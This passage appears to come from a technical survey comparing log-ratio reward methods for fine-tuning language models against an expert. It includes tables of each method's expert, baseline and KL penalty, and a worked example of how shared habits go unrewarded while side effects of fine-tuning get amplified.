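The notation in these papers is inconsistent. Most write π_ref for the baseline, but Wu and colleagues use it for the expert policy, and Bou and colleagues write p_ref for the distribution of expert answers. Confusing the baseline with the expert reverses the sign of the log-ratio, so the table lists what each method compares.

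| Method | Expert's part | Baseline in the reward | Penalty during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues (2024) | Demonstrations | Fixed earlier model | KL towards the same model |
| *Beyond Imitation* | Finished fine-tuned model | Halfway checkpoint | KL, with almost no weight |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | Current model shown a demonstration | Current policy | None beyond the reward itself |
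| PARED | Demonstrations | Mixture of initial and recent responses | KL towards the starting model |
| RAL | Expert answers | Current policy's answers | KL towards the starting model |
| Wu and colleagues | A stronger model's solutions | Uniform | Entropy bonus |

In the last row, the current policy serves only as the sampling policy, not as the baseline, because importance weights correct for its use. The classifiers in PARED and RAL make no such correction, so the policy's own text is the baseline in those methods.

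### Habits that both models share

A log-ratio reward is zero for anything that the expert and the baseline do equally often. Suppose fine-tuning changes some of a model's habits and leaves others alone. Treating each habit as a separate choice, the last column of the table shows the result of using the log-ratio as the reward and the model before fine-tuning as the reference policy, but with half the weight on the KL penalty.

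| Habit | Before fine-tuning | After | Log-ratio reward | With half the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes grammatically | 99% | 99% | 0 | 99% |
| Repeats a popular misconception | 30% | 30% | 0 | 30% |
| Answers the question first | 20% | 60% | 1.10 | 90% |
| Admits uncertainty | 40% | 30% | −0.29 | 22% |

The reward does not increase for good grammar or decrease for repeating the misconception. The policy keeps both only because the KL penalty holds it close to the earlier model. With a different model as the reference policy, it would have that model's grammar and misconceptions instead.

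The last row shows a different risk. Fine-tuning made the model slightly less likely to admit uncertainty, perhaps by accident, and further training on the log-ratio exaggerates the change. The reward includes both what the demonstrations were meant to teach and the side effects of training on them, with no way to tell them apart.

The result also depends on whether the fine-tuned model or the demonstrations serve as the expert. Suppose the demonstrators repeat the misconception only 5 per cent of the time, but the fine-tuned model still repeats it 30 per cent of the time, as the earlier model did. The log-ratio of the fine-tuned model to the earlier one is still zero. A classifier that compares the demonstrations with the model's own text could instead assign the misconception a log-ratio of log(0.05/0.30), or about −1.79. PARED could detect this difference only if it affected one of the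 eight features, such as the helpfulness score.
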